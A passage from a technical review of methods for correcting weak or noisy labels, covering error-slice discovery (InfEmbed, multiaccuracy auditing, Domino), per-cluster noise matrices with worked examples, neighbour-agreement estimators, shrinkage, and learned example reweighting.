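Two errors can look alike and have different causes, or look different and have the same one. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore group examples by which training data affected them. Their method, InfEmbed, uses influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test example z would change if someone retrained the model without a training example z′:

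$$I(z',z) = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Listing the influence of every training example on z would give a vector as long as the training set. Wang and colleagues shorten it by approximating H⁻¹ as MΛ⁻¹Mᵀ, where M has only 100 columns in most of their experiments. Each example then gets an influence embedding of 100 numbers,

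$$\mu(z) = \Lambda^{-1/2} M^{\top}\, \nabla L(z)$$

and the influence of z′ on z is the dot product of their embeddings. They prove that examples with similar influence embeddings also have similar influences from the whole training set. The rest of the method is k-means on these embeddings. A variant keeps splitting clusters until it finds one that is larger than a chosen size and less accurate than a chosen threshold, so the user doesn't have to guess the number of clusters.

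The formula is easier to interpret if only the last layer of the network counts. Two examples with representations x and x′, true labels y and y′ (as vectors with a 1 for the true class) and predicted probabilities p and p′ then tend to share a cluster when the following product is large:

$$(y-p)^{\top}(y'-p')\; x^{\top}x'$$

The first factor measures how similar the mistakes are, and the second how similar the inputs are. If the model gives a complaint only a 10 per cent chance of being one, the complaint's error vector is (0.9, −0.9), and the first factor for two such complaints is 1.62. For a missed complaint and an equally confident false alarm, it is −1.62. For a missed complaint and a thank-you note that the model classified correctly with 95 per cent confidence, it is −0.09, so the note has almost no effect on the cluster. This achieves the same separation as Domino's label terms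 without a setting like γ to tune.

InfEmbed can also group examples that an ordinary embedding would keep apart. On a set of natural photographs, one low-accuracy cluster contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training images that most harmed the predictions in this cluster all showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake.

Wang and colleagues tested InfEmbed on the planted slices from the Domino benchmark. These are the precision-at-10 scores, with Domino's first and InfEmbed's second:

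| Data | Rare subclass | Correlation | Mislabelled subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.40 / 0.65 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.60 / 0.67 |
| Medical images | 0.39 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.73 |
| Medical time series | 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.81 |

InfEmbed did better in every setting except mislabelled time series, and its largest gains came where the failing subclass was rare. On part of SpotCheck, a benchmark of synthetic images with planted failures, InfEmbed found 91 per cent of the failures, compared with 85 for PlaneSpot, 79 for Spotlight and 64 for Domino. It also had the highest false discovery rate, at 15 per cent compared with 7 for PlaneSpot and Domino.

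The test closest to text labelling used AG News, a dataset of news stories in four categories. A fine-tuned language model classified 7,600 stories and made 475 errors. Nine of InfEmbed's 25 clusters contained 452 stories with an average accuracy of 3 per cent, and so held more than 90 per cent of all the errors. This is weaker evidence of a shared cause than the content of the clusters, because the embeddings already include the difference between the true label and the prediction, which groups errors together whatever the stories are about. One cluster consisted of 45 business stories that the model had labelled "world", and Wang and colleagues suspect that country names misled it. Another held 139 stories, mostly about technology companies, that were labelled "business" by the model and "science" in the dataset, and they suspect that the dataset was wrong.

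InfEmbed is the hardest of these methods to apply to a labeller. It needs the gradients of the model that made the errors and some of its training data, which rules out crowds, hand-written rules and most commercial language models. Someone who trained the small supervisor could use it. Others could train a network to imitate the weak labels, as Gold Loss Correction does in its first step, and compute the influences from that network. Wang and colleagues did not test this, and the network might make its errors for different reasons than the labeller does.

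### Auditing by regression

Slices can also come from a simple model that predicts the errors directly. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, start from a classifier f that gives each input a probability between 0 and 1, and call it multiaccurate if every test function c in some collection satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,(f(x)-y(x))\big] \le \alpha$$

The residual f(x) − y(x) is −1 when f is certain that a real complaint is not one. If c is 1 on sarcastic messages and 0 elsewhere, the condition limits how much f can overpredict complaints on sarcastic messages, and −c limits how much f can underpredict them. A small gold set can't check every possible c, so the collection contains only functions that a simple learner can express.

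To audit f, Kim and colleagues train such a learner, a ridge regression or a shallow decision tree, to predict the residual from the input's features. If its predictions h(x) correlate with the true residuals, f is biased in a way that h can locate. Multiaccuracy Boost, their correction algorithm, repeats the audit and uses each result:

1. Divide the inputs into those that the original classifier called 0 and those that it called 1.
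2. Fit the auditor to the residuals in each part and in the whole, if possible on fresh gold labels, and keep the version that finds the largest bias.
3. Stop if that bias is at most α. Otherwise multiply f(x) by e^(−ηh(x)), where η is a step size, rescale so that the class probabilities add up to one, and return to step 2.

Dividing the inputs by the original answer lets the auditor look for missed complaints and false alarms separately. The auditor doesn't need an input's true label to score it, so it can score the whole pool.

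The method must be adapted for a weak supervisor that gives only its top answer, because multiplication cannot change a probability of exactly 0. It can sensibly start from the global noise matrix, so that the regional correction refines the single-matrix correction. Of the 700 gold messages that supervisor C calls "not a complaint", 100 are complaints, so each such message starts with a 0.14 probability of being a complaint. If the regression perfectly isolates the sarcastic messages among them and η is 1, three rounds raise their probability to 0.28, 0.45 and then 0.58, which reverses the label.

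Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on a classifier that had been trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities to tell men from women. They audited it with 855 faces from a dataset balanced by skin tone and sex, without giving the auditor information about skin tone, and measured the error on 415 others. Overall error fell from 9.9 to 3.9 per cent. For darker-skinned women it fell from 39.8 to 12.5 per cent, but for darker-skinned men it rose from 1.0 to 2.9 per cent. Their "do no harm" theorem permits this rise, since it limits the final error for any sufficiently large group that the auditor can pick out to three times the original error plus a small constant.

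This is a good result for 855 labels, about the size of the gold set in the running example. But retraining the last two layers of the network on the same images reduced the total error further, to 2.2 per cent. Multiaccuracy Boost did better when the audit set was smaller, and it works without access to the network. It was weaker at naming slices, since it was among the older methods that recovered at most 23 per cent of the planted slices in the Domino benchmark.

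The test again used an ordinary classifier. The theory also covers a weak supervisor, because Kim and colleagues assume nothing about where f comes from and allow for an adversary who chose f to fail on one group.

### Carrying a slice over to the pool

For the mixture models, someone has to decide which pool messages belong to each slice without knowing their true labels. The simplest way is to drop the true-label term and use the rest of the model:

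$$P(S_j \mid z,\tilde{y}) \;\propto\; P(S_j)\,P(z \mid S_j)\,P(\tilde{y} \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Domino treats the true label and the prediction as independent within each component. The probability that a pool message belongs to class y is therefore the average of the components' shares of class y, weighted by the probability that the message belongs to each component.

Hua, Jin and colleagues, in *Discover, Explain, Improve*, built this step into Edisa, a relative of Domino for text. Edisa models the distance between the true label and the predicted probabilities, and for an unlabelled text it sums the likelihoods over every possible label. It marks a text as error-prone if the text falls in a component with low accuracy. They propose, among other uses, reversing the prediction on every error-prone text, and they report that using such slices improves a classifier without retraining. Their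 tests also used classifiers, not labellers.

Summing over the possible labels differs from dropping the label term when the model raises that term to a power, as Domino does with γ. With γ = 10, the sum is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.002, for a component that is half complaints, and about 0.9 for one that is 99 per cent complaints. Dropping the term avoids making a pool message hundreds of times more likely to join the purer component for reasons unrelated to the message.

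Without the true label, the mixture model also can no longer separate groups with similar embeddings. In the gold set, Domino could separate the missed sarcastic complaints from the thank-you notes only because their true labels differ. In the pool, both have the weak label "not a complaint" and nearly the same embedding. The region there contains 9,000 missed complaints and 10,000 thank-you notes, and each message gets a 47 per cent chance of being a complaint. Although the method has found the slice and described it correctly, reversing all of these labels would correct 9,000 and make 10,000 wrong, while leaving them alone would keep the 9,000 errors.

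If the embedding places sarcastic messages in a region of their own, almost nothing is lost, because the embedding alone then determines which messages belong to the region. So the correction depends on the embedding much more than the diagnosis does. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that general pretrained embeddings beat the audited classifier's own by nearly 15 points of precision on photographs, even with the true labels available. Published recovery rates are probably higher than those a pool would give, because the slicing functions in the Domino benchmark could use the true labels of the test data. InfEmbed depends on true labels even more, because without them there is no loss and so no gradient to embed.

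The small gold set is another obstacle. Eyuboglu and colleagues ran Domino on validation sets of tens of thousands of examples. With 25 components and 128-dimensional embeddings, the mixture has 6,400 means and variances, far too many to estimate from 1,000 gold messages. But only the true-label part of the model needs gold labels. The pool can supply the embeddings and weak labels, so in a two-class task gold labels are needed to estimate only one number per component, the share of complaints. Expectation-maximisation can handle this mix of labelled and unlabelled examples, although the Domino benchmark did not test it. The gold set must still contain some examples of the failure, as Wang and colleagues warn about their own method, and a random sample may miss rare slices.

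### Slices defined by concepts and descriptions

Recent methods define slices in terms that people can read from the start. CB-SLICE (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) works on networks that first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then derive the class from them. It finds the concepts whose values most affect the wrong answers and clusters the errors by how the network scored those concepts. On four image datasets it matched or beat the alternatives. On Waterbirds, where the background misleads classifiers about the type of bird, its precision-at-10 was 0.83, against 0.62 for Domino on the same jointly trained network.

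CB-SLICE needs a list of concepts and labels for them, which few weak-supervision projects have. It also clusters only the errors, which makes the failures easier to tell apart but leaves out the correct answers needed to calculate how often the supervisor is right on similar inputs. Correcting the pool requires that rate, so anyone who wants to do so would have to assign the gold inputs that the supervisor labelled correctly to the clusters afterwards.

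In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model first proposes reasons why an object detector might fail, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each description. The method keeps a description if the detector's error rate rises with the score, which filters out plausible guesses that don't affect the detector. On a benchmark with expert-defined slices, the method's precision-at-10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative.

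These comparisons depend heavily on the setup. Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues report 0.53 for Domino on the same dataset with an ordinary network. Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set, where the misleading backgrounds dominate, so they probably had fewer examples of the failure. A gold set drawn from an equally lopsided source might produce similarly poor results.

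A description can also solve the membership problem, because checking whether an input fits it requires no true label. Zhang and colleagues scored the images in a large training set against their bicycle description and gave the matching images more weight when they retrained the detector. Its mean average precision for bicycles rose to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after the same retraining without the weights. This shows that a slice can carry over to a large dataset, but not that it can correct bad labels there, because the training labels were not weak.

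Descriptions are more useful when the feature that causes the error is easier to recognise than the right answer. In the AG News example, a list of country names would find the stories at risk, though it could not decide which of them are about business. For the customer messages, a language model could score the entire pool against a description such as "a complaint in the form of praise". But a model that can recognise such complaints could also label them correctly, so the project would have a better supervisor and no need for the slice.

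## The case for a separate noise matrix in each cluster

In a cluster that mixes sarcastic complaints with thank-you notes, reversing every suspect label would spoil more labels than it fixed. A noise matrix for that cluster holds more information because it has a separate row for each class. C labels 10 per cent of the complaints there "complaint" and none of the thank-you notes. If the student can tell the two kinds of message apart, forward correction with this matrix divides each kind's share of "complaint" labels by 0.10. This correctly gives the sarcastic complaints a complaint probability of 1 and the thank-you notes 0. The global matrix would divide by 0.75 instead, which gives the sarcastic complaints only 0.13.

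Using a separate noise matrix for each cluster keeps the theory behind forward correction but relaxes its least realistic assumption, that one matrix fits the whole dataset. If the supervisor's error rates for each class are constant within a cluster, the student's best prediction there is the true class probability, as it is for a whole dataset with class-level noise.

### One matrix per cluster

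The method has three steps.

1. Embed the gold inputs and the weakly labelled pool with the same model, and group them into M clusters.
2. In each cluster k, estimate a matrix from the gold inputs that fall there:

$$\hat{T}_k(i,j) = \frac{\text{gold inputs in cluster } k \text{ with true class } i \text{ and weak label } j}{\text{gold inputs in cluster } k \text{ with true class } i}$$

3. Train the student on the pool with forward correction, using for each input x the matrix of its own cluster k(x), so that the loss is

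$$-\log \sum_i \hat{T}_{k(x)}(i,\tilde{y})\,q_i(x)$$

The student doesn't need the clusters or the matrices after training. If the supervisor never labelled the gold inputs, the averaging step of Gold Loss Correction also works inside a cluster.

The number of clusters can range from one, which gives the global matrix, to one per input, which gives T(x) with at most one gold label to estimate each matrix. Other methods also fall between these extremes. *Part-dependent Label Noise* (2020) writes each input's matrix as a weighted average of a few shared matrices, with weights that depend on the parts of the input. A cluster matrix is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Cheng and colleagues argue that such simple forms must cause large approximation errors, so they train a network to output a matrix for each input. *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition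 Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (2021) also uses a network, but its matrix gives the probability of each noisy label given the input's most probable class, which is easier to infer from noisy data than the true label. Both methods train their networks on inputs whose correct labels they infer from the weak ones, and that inference is hardest in regions where the supervisor is mostly wrong.

A cluster matrix assumes that, within the cluster, the chance of each weak label depends only on the true class. As with the global matrix, when the supervisor always gives its top answer, this assumption holds only if the student cannot tell the mislabeled inputs from others of the same class.

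### A worked example with two clusters

Suppose a pool has 10,000 inputs in two classes, 0 and 1. Cluster A has 8,000 inputs, half in each class, and the supervisor mislabels 5 per cent of each class. Cluster B has 2,000 inputs, 70 per cent of them in class 1, and the supervisor mislabels 80 per cent of class 1 and 5 per cent of class 0.

| Cluster | Class 1, label 1 | Class 1, label 0 | Class 0, label 0 | Class 0, label 1 | Accuracy |
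|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,800 | 200 | 3,800 | 200 | 95.0% |
| B | 280 | 1,120 | 570 | 30 | 42.5% |
| Both | 4,080 | 1,320 | 4,370 | 230 | 84.5% |

The global matrix gives a miss rate of 0.244 (1,320/5,400) and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 (230/4,600). The simplest way to use a matrix is to replace each weak label with the most probable true class. Over the whole pool, an input labelled 0 has a 23 per cent chance (1,320/5,690) of belonging to class 1, and an input labelled 1 has a 95 per cent chance. Neither label changes, so accuracy stays at 84.5 per cent.

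In cluster B, an input labelled 0 has a 66 per cent chance (1,120/1,690) of belonging to class 1. Correcting with B's own matrix therefore changes all of B's 0-labels to 1s, which corrects 1,120 labels and makes 570 correct labels wrong. Cluster A's labels stay the same, and accuracy over the pool rises to 90.0 per cent.

The calculation uses both B's matrix and B's class shares. If it used B's matrix with the whole pool's class 1 share of 54 per cent, the chance that a 0-label is wrong would be 49.7 per cent, and no label would change. If it used the global matrix with B's true class 1 share of 70 per cent, the chance would be 38 per cent.

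Forward correction can estimate the class share from the weak labels. In B, 310 of the 2,000 inputs have the label 1, a share of 0.155. If the student treats B as a whole and gives every input in it the same probability q of belonging to class 1, the global matrix leads to

$$0.756\,q + 0.05\,(1-q) = 0.155 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.15$$

and B's own matrix to

$$0.20\,q + 0.05\,(1-q) = 0.155 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 0.70$$

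The second answer is the true share. The first is slightly lower than the share of 1-labels the student would have learned without correction.

A student that can tell the two classes apart inside B gains more from B's own matrix. In B, the weak supervisor gives the label 1 to 20 per cent of class 1 and 5 per cent of class 0. With the global matrix, the student outputs 0.21 for class 1 and 0 for class 0, so it answers 0 throughout B and gets 86 per cent of the pool right. With B's matrix, it outputs 1 and 0, and with enough data every answer is correct.

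That result depends on the supervisor's errors being random. Suppose the errors in A still average out, but the student can learn exactly which inputs of B the supervisor gets wrong. The forward-corrected student then reproduces B's weak labels and gets 88.5 per cent of the pool right. A student trained on the relabelled pool would get 94.0 per cent right, because relabelling depends on the proportion of wrong labels in the cluster and not on which inputs have them. So the better way to apply a cluster's matrix depends on how well the student can learn where the errors fall within the cluster.

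### How much error rates differ between clusters

Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, measured such differences in labels that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave to research papers and web articles. In each of five datasets they formed twice as many clusters as classes. They used reference labels to compute the model's accuracy for each class in each cluster, leaving out combinations with fewer than 20 examples. On DBLP, a collection of computer science papers, the model labelled 64.7 per cent of the "Database" papers correctly, but its accuracy on them ranged from 21.6 per cent in the hardest cluster to 81.0 per cent in the easiest. The wrong classes it chose also differed between clusters.

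Averaged over classes, the gap between the best and worst cluster was at least 55 points on four datasets and 14 points on the fifth, PubMed. These gaps are somewhat exaggerated, because the largest and smallest of several noisy estimates tend to lie further apart than the true values. But chance doesn't explain them, since Thapaliya and colleagues found no significant difference between clusters when they ran the same test on artificial class-level noise. They also relabelled the data with the newer GPT-5.4 mini and report that its errors were still uneven on two of the datasets.

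Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable answers. DBLP's classes come from the venue where a paper appeared, so a "Database" paper in a cluster full of machine-learning papers may be about machine learning. The test also shows only that error rates differ between clusters, not that they are uniform within each one. Two regions with opposite problems could share a cluster, and the cluster's matrix would then fit neither.

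### Estimating the matrices from anchor points

*Extended T* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) estimates a matrix for each cluster without a gold set. The method trains a network on the noisy labels, uses it to look for anchor points, and clusters its representations. It then takes each row of a cluster's matrix from the weak-label probabilities at that cluster's anchor points. It also covers images that belong to none of the listed classes, such as strangers' faces in a dataset of celebrities, by adding a row for them to the matrix.

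Estimating a matrix for each cluster requires anchor points for every class in that cluster, so Xia and colleagues keep the number of clusters small and test two and three. This requirement conflicts with a good embedding's tendency to produce clusters dominated by one class. In a cluster made up only of sarcastic complaints, the method would have to use another sarcastic complaint as its anchor for "not a complaint". Both rows of the matrix would then be 0.10 and 0.90, and a matrix with identical rows cannot correct anything. A gold set avoids this problem because it shows which classes are present, and the missing row can come from the global matrix.

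### Estimating the matrices from agreement among neighbours

Weak labels on similar inputs also carry information about error rates. Supervisor C's 10 per cent rate of "complaint" labels on sarcastic messages fitted three explanations: all are complaints and C misses most, none are and C raises false alarms, or 10 per cent are and C makes no mistakes. Suppose that neighbouring messages share a true class and that C errs on each independently. Two neighbours would then both get the label "complaint" 1 per cent of the time under either of the first two explanations, and 10 per cent of the time under the third. The agreement rate can therefore rule out the third explanation, which the overall label rate cannot.

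Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, turn this idea into an estimator. They take each input with its two nearest neighbours and count how often each combination of weak labels occurs. With two classes, let p be the share of class 1, and let a and b be the chances that class 1 and class 0 inputs get the label 1. The frequencies of one, two and three 1-labels are then

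$$p\,a+(1-p)\,b, \qquad p\,a^2+(1-p)\,b^2, \qquad p\,a^3+(1-p)\,b^3$$

which gives three equations for three unknowns. Zhu and colleagues prove that such frequencies determine the matrix for any number of classes, and that the same holds inside a neighbourhood with its own matrix. Four conditions must hold:

- An input and its two nearest neighbours share a true class. On CIFAR-10 this was true of over 99.9 per cent of images when a network trained on clean labels supplied the features. It was true of about 88 per cent when the network had trained on labels with 20 per cent input-dependent noise, and of about 79 per cent at 40 per cent noise.
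- Once the true class is fixed, the supervisor errs independently on neighbouring inputs.
- The matrix is the same throughout the neighbourhood, and such neighbourhoods cover the dataset.
- The matrix has an inverse, and inputs of each class get their own label more often than any other.

They built 300 neighbourhoods of 250 images for CIFAR-10 and applied forward correction with the local matrices. On labels from crowd workers, the local matrices had an average estimation error of 0.110, compared with 0.097 for the global matrix, so using small neighbourhoods did not make the estimates much less accurate. For CIFAR-100, whose matrix has 10,000 entries, they used only five neighbourhoods of 10,000 images.

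Cluster B breaks the fourth condition, because its class 1 inputs get the label 0 four times as often as the label 1. The equations still have only two solutions, the true one and its mirror image with the classes swapped. The condition that de Juan and colleagues use for global matrices would pick the true one, since it requires only that the label 1 be more common in class 1 than in class 0, and in B the rates are 0.20 and 0.05. But the evidence for either solution is weak, because two neighbours in B both get the label 1 in 2.9 per cent of cases, against 2.4 per cent if the labels were unrelated to class, and that difference is almost too small to measure with 2,000 inputs.

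The problem is worse in a cluster that contains only sarcastic complaints. The fourth condition rules out the correct explanation, that C misses 90 per cent of them, and selects the explanation that none are complaints. If C also labels close neighbours alike, as a model or a rule often will, the few complaints it catches will be next to each other. The agreement rate then approaches 10 per cent, and the equations imply that C makes no mistakes.

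Thapaliya and colleagues estimate reliability more simply, by computing the share of each input's neighbours that got the same label and averaging it by cluster and label. On PubMed, this estimate matched the model's true accuracy of about 88 per cent. In cluster B it would be badly wrong. About 85 per cent of an input's neighbours there have the label 0, so 0-labels would look reliable, although only 34 per cent of them are correct. Fewer than 20 per cent of neighbours would share a 1-label, although 90 per cent of 1-labels are correct. Thapaliya and colleagues acknowledge that neighbours with the same mistake make their estimate too high. Agreement therefore works best where the supervisor is mostly right, so gold labels matter most in the other regions.

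### Relabelling, dropping and down-weighting

Someone who knows a cluster's error rates can also change the training data and then train the student as usual. Relabelling in the worked example gave every input in B the same class, but an input's neighbours can help choose its label individually. *LM-mixup* (2025) does this for quality scores from 0 to 5 that a language model gave to training examples. It estimates one noise matrix for the whole dataset, counts the scores among an example's nearest neighbours, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the most probable true score. The same calculation works with a cluster's matrix.

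If ten neighbouring inputs in B share a true class, the chance that this class is 1 is 30 per cent when none of them has the label 1, 67 per cent when one does and 90 per cent when two do. A majority vote would return class 0 in all three cases. Like the estimator of Zhu and colleagues, this calculation requires the label errors to be independent.

Relabelling can also replace correct labels with wrong ones. Thapaliya and colleagues change a label only if enough neighbours support the student's prediction, and they require more support where the old label seems reliable. Of the 4,787 changes their system made, 56.8 per cent produced the true class and 23.0 per cent overwrote a correct label.

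Dropping a bad cluster avoids new errors but gives up its information. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) describes a way to find such clusters, by clustering the training inputs within each labelled class to look for hidden subclasses. A cluster of mostly mislabelled inputs should contain very few gold inputs of that class, so it is a candidate for removal. A rare but correctly labelled subclass would look much the same, and the paper warns that the two become hard to separate once the wrong labels outnumber the smallest real subclass. In the worked example, dropping B leaves 8,000 labels that are 95 per cent accurate, but the student never sees an input like those in B.

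Down-weighting keeps every input but changes how much each label counts. Xia and colleagues multiply the loss for an input by

$$\frac{q_{\tilde{y}}(x)}{\sum_i T_k(i,\tilde{y})\,q_i(x)}$$

which is the estimated chance that the weak label is true, divided by the chance that the supervisor would give that label. For B as a whole, each 0-label gets a weight of 0.30/0.845, or 0.36, and each 1-label a weight of 0.70/0.155, or 4.5. The 1,690 zeros then count as 600 and the 310 ones as 1,400, which are the true class sizes. With the global matrix, both weights would be close to 1.

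Thapaliya and colleagues instead use reliability to adjust the confidence threshold for accepting the student's own predictions as extra training labels. They set a higher threshold in unreliable clusters. They avoid forward correction, arguing that it relies on a single matrix, but Zhu and colleagues show that it can use local matrices.

### Shrinking a cluster's matrix towards the global one

Some clusters will contain too few gold inputs of a class for a usable estimate. If a cluster has three gold complaints and the supervisor missed two, the raw miss rate of 67 per cent means little. The usual remedy in statistics is shrinkage, which combines the cluster's estimate with the global one and gives the cluster more weight as its evidence grows:

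$$\tilde{T}_k(i,j) = \frac{n_{k,i}\,\hat{T}_k(i,j) + m\,\hat{T}(i,j)}{n_{k,i}+m}$$

Here n with subscripts k and i is the number of gold inputs of class i in cluster k, and m is the weight given to the global estimate, measured in gold labels. With m at 20 and a global miss rate of 24.4 per cent, the cluster with three complaints gets a miss rate of 30 per cent. A class with no gold inputs in the cluster uses the corresponding row of the global matrix.

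Zhu and colleagues use a related formula for their CIFAR-10 matrices, but they weight the local row by the estimated share of that class in the neighbourhood. This protects rows for classes that are absent or nearly absent, but the pull towards the global matrix never disappears, however many labels there are. Thapaliya and colleagues switch completely, to the cluster's average and then to the global one, when a combination of cluster and class has too little evidence. On a large citation dataset with 40 classes, 97 per cent of the combinations had too little, so almost all the local estimates were replaced.

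Shrinkage makes the matrices less accurate in the clusters that most need correction, because it pulls them towards an average that understates their error rates. Suppose that B has 140 gold inputs of class 1 and m is 20. Shrinkage then lowers B's estimated miss rate only from 0.80 to 0.73, but forward correction on B as a whole now infers a class 1 share of 0.48 instead of 0.70. This happens because the two rows of B's matrix are so similar that a small error in either has a large effect. It is safer to take the class share directly from the gold inputs in B. With a share of 0.70 and the shrunken matrix, the chance that a 0-label is wrong is still 64 per cent, so relabelling gives the same result as before.

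One can also choose m with the gold set by holding out part of it, estimating the matrices from the rest with several values of m, and keeping the value that best predicts the supervisor's labels on the held-out part. If the clusters hardly differ, the best value will be large and each cluster's matrix will be close to the global one.

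## The case for judging each label on its own

A cluster's matrix gives every input in the cluster the same correction. In the two-cluster example, relabelling cluster B fixed 1,120 labels but made 570 correct ones wrong, because B's error rates don't separate the wrong 0-labels from the right ones. A trust score is estimated for each label separately, so it can be low for the 1,120 wrong labels and high for the 570 correct ones.

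Trust scores are also more general than clusters. Correcting by cluster is the same as giving every 0-label in B a score of 0.34 and every 1-label a score of 0.90. The real probabilities need not be constant inside B or jump at its edge, and the edge depends on how many clusters someone asked for. A function that scores an input from its features can reproduce the cluster's rates if they are right and fit a finer pattern if they are not. If it is trained to predict errors, it can also learn which features matter, including faint signals such as tone, whereas k-means groups messages by whatever varies most in the embedding, which may be their subject.

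This flexibility requires more gold labels, since a finer pattern takes more evidence to learn. A score also doesn't always identify the right answer. With two classes, if a label is probably wrong, the other class is probably right, but with ten classes, nine candidates remain.

Researchers use the gold set to score weak labels in two ways. Learned reweighting treats the gold inputs as examples of right answers and favours weak labels that are consistent with them. Trust functions treat them as examples of the supervisor's successes and failures, and predict whether a new label is right.

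### Learned reweighting

Many older methods weight training examples by their loss. A large loss may mean that the label is wrong, but it may also mean that the example belongs to a rare class that the student hasn't learned yet. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, argued that only a small gold set, representative of the data on which the student will be tested, can settle which it is. Write ℓ_i for the student's loss on weakly labelled example i, g_j for its loss on gold example j, and θ for its parameters. The best weights are those that make the trained student do best on the M gold examples:

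$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \ge 0} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} g_j\big(\theta^*(w)\big), \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

Solving this exactly would mean training a new student for every candidate set of weights. Ren and colleagues approximate it at each training step instead:

1. Draw a batch of weakly labelled examples and a batch of gold examples.
2. Take a trial step in which each weakly labelled example i has its own small weight ε_i, so that the parameters move to θ − α Σ ε_i ∇ℓ_i(θ), where α is the learning rate.
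3. Measure the average gold loss G after the trial step, and compute how it changes with each ε_i when all of them are zero.
4. Give each example a weight proportional to how much it lowers G, or zero if it raises G, and scale the weights in the batch to add up to one.
5. Undo the trial step and take a real one with these weights.

By the chain rule, the derivative in step 3 is

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial \varepsilon_i}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\alpha\,\nabla G(\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

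so the weight of example i is proportional to the larger of zero and ∇G(θ)ᵀ∇ℓ_i(θ). An example counts only if a step that lowers its own loss would also lower the gold loss.

For the last layer of the network, this dot product is the one InfEmbed uses to group errors (input similarity times mistake similarity). Here it is summed over the gold examples in the batch, and the pool example's error is computed from its weak label. Suppose the student initially gives every message a 50 per cent chance of being a complaint. A gold sarcastic complaint then has the error vector (0.5, −0.5). A similar pool message that supervisor C labelled "not a complaint" has (−0.5, 0.5), which gives a mistake factor of −0.5 and pushes its weight to zero. A similar message that C labelled "complaint" has a factor of 0.5 and keeps some weight. The method can therefore discard C's mistakes and keep its correct labels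 within one region, without anyone defining the region's boundary.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with artificial class-level noise, flipping 40 per cent of the labels to random classes, and used 1,000 gold images. Training with learned weights reached 86.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.0 for ordinary training and 78.7 for ordinary training followed by further training on the gold images. But weights drawn at random, without using the gold labels, reached 86.1, so most of the gain in this test had little to do with identifying wrong labels. Ren and colleagues suspect that random weights keep the network from memorising wrong labels.

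A second test moved 40 per cent of the labels into one "background" class, and the choice of weights mattered more. With only ten gold images per class, random weights reached 69.5 per cent accuracy and learned weights 86.7. The strongest simple alternatives, which also trained further on those gold images, came within a point or two of learned weights on CIFAR-10 and within four on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was only about 2 points lower with 15 gold images in total, and it stopped improving beyond about 100. The method takes roughly three times as long as ordinary training.

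### Why reweighting works early and can fail late

Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed a close variant in which every example starts with a weight of ½ and each step moves it up or down between 0 and 1. They assume two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a squared loss and very wide networks. The weight of example i then rises in proportion to

$$u_i \sum_{j} K(x_i, x_j)\,u_j$$

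The sum runs over the m gold examples, u is the student's prediction minus the label, and K measures how strongly training on one input changes the prediction for another. The student initially predicts 0 everywhere, so the expression starts as ỹ_i Σ K(x_i, x_j) y_j, where ỹ_i is the weak label. The sum is a vote of the gold labels in which inputs similar to x_i count more, and the weight rises if the weak label agrees with the vote.

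The main theorem assumes that K is above some margin γ for two inputs of the same class and below −γ for two inputs of different classes. With suitable step sizes and a wide enough network, training then goes through three phases with high probability.

- In the first phase, correct labels gain weight and wrong ones lose it, until all correct labels have weight 1 and all wrong ones 0. This takes about 1/(mαηγ) steps, where α and η are the step sizes for the weights and the student.
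- In the second, the weights stay there while the student's error on the gold set shrinks almost to zero.
- In the third, the gold errors u_j are so small that approximation errors drown out the signal. Wrong labels can regain weight, and the student can start to learn them. In an experiment with two handwritten digits, the weights of wrong labels did drift slightly above zero late in training.

The theorem applies regardless of how the label errors arose, so it covers supervisor C as well as supervisor A. This is the strongest theoretical argument for weighting labels individually, because Gold Loss Correction has no comparable guarantee for errors that vary within a class.

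The argument depends mostly on the assumption about K. If it holds, the vote of the gold labels has the right sign for every input, so the gold set could label the entire pool without the supervisor. Zhang and colleagues relax the assumption so that similarities only have to be higher within a class than between classes, after subtracting a constant. With a balanced gold set, the vote is then still right everywhere. Both versions of the assumption would fail if the network represented sarcastic complaints like thank-you notes. The 100 gold examples of each kind would cancel each other out, and the weak label would get no useful score. Clustering by embedding also failed in this case.

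The third phase suggests that users of this method should stop updating the weights once the gold loss levels off. It is less clear how much the drift matters in practice. Ren and colleagues' student kept its accuracy until the end of training, while the uncorrected network began to copy wrong labels. Their variant recomputes the weights at every step, so their result may not conflict with the drift.

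Zhang and colleagues also propose a method that needs less compute and avoids the fading signal by leaving out the errors u. It gives an example more weight if its features are closest, on average, to those of gold examples from the class given by its weak label. With 2,000 gold images and 40 per cent of the CIFAR-100 labels moved to related classes, it reached 73.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 61.7 for the best competitor, FINE. On CIFAR-10 with 50 per cent random noise, it was no better than FINE. FINE uses no gold labels, so the 2,000 gold images probably explain part of the gap on CIFAR-100.

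### Scoring by loss, and rewriting labels

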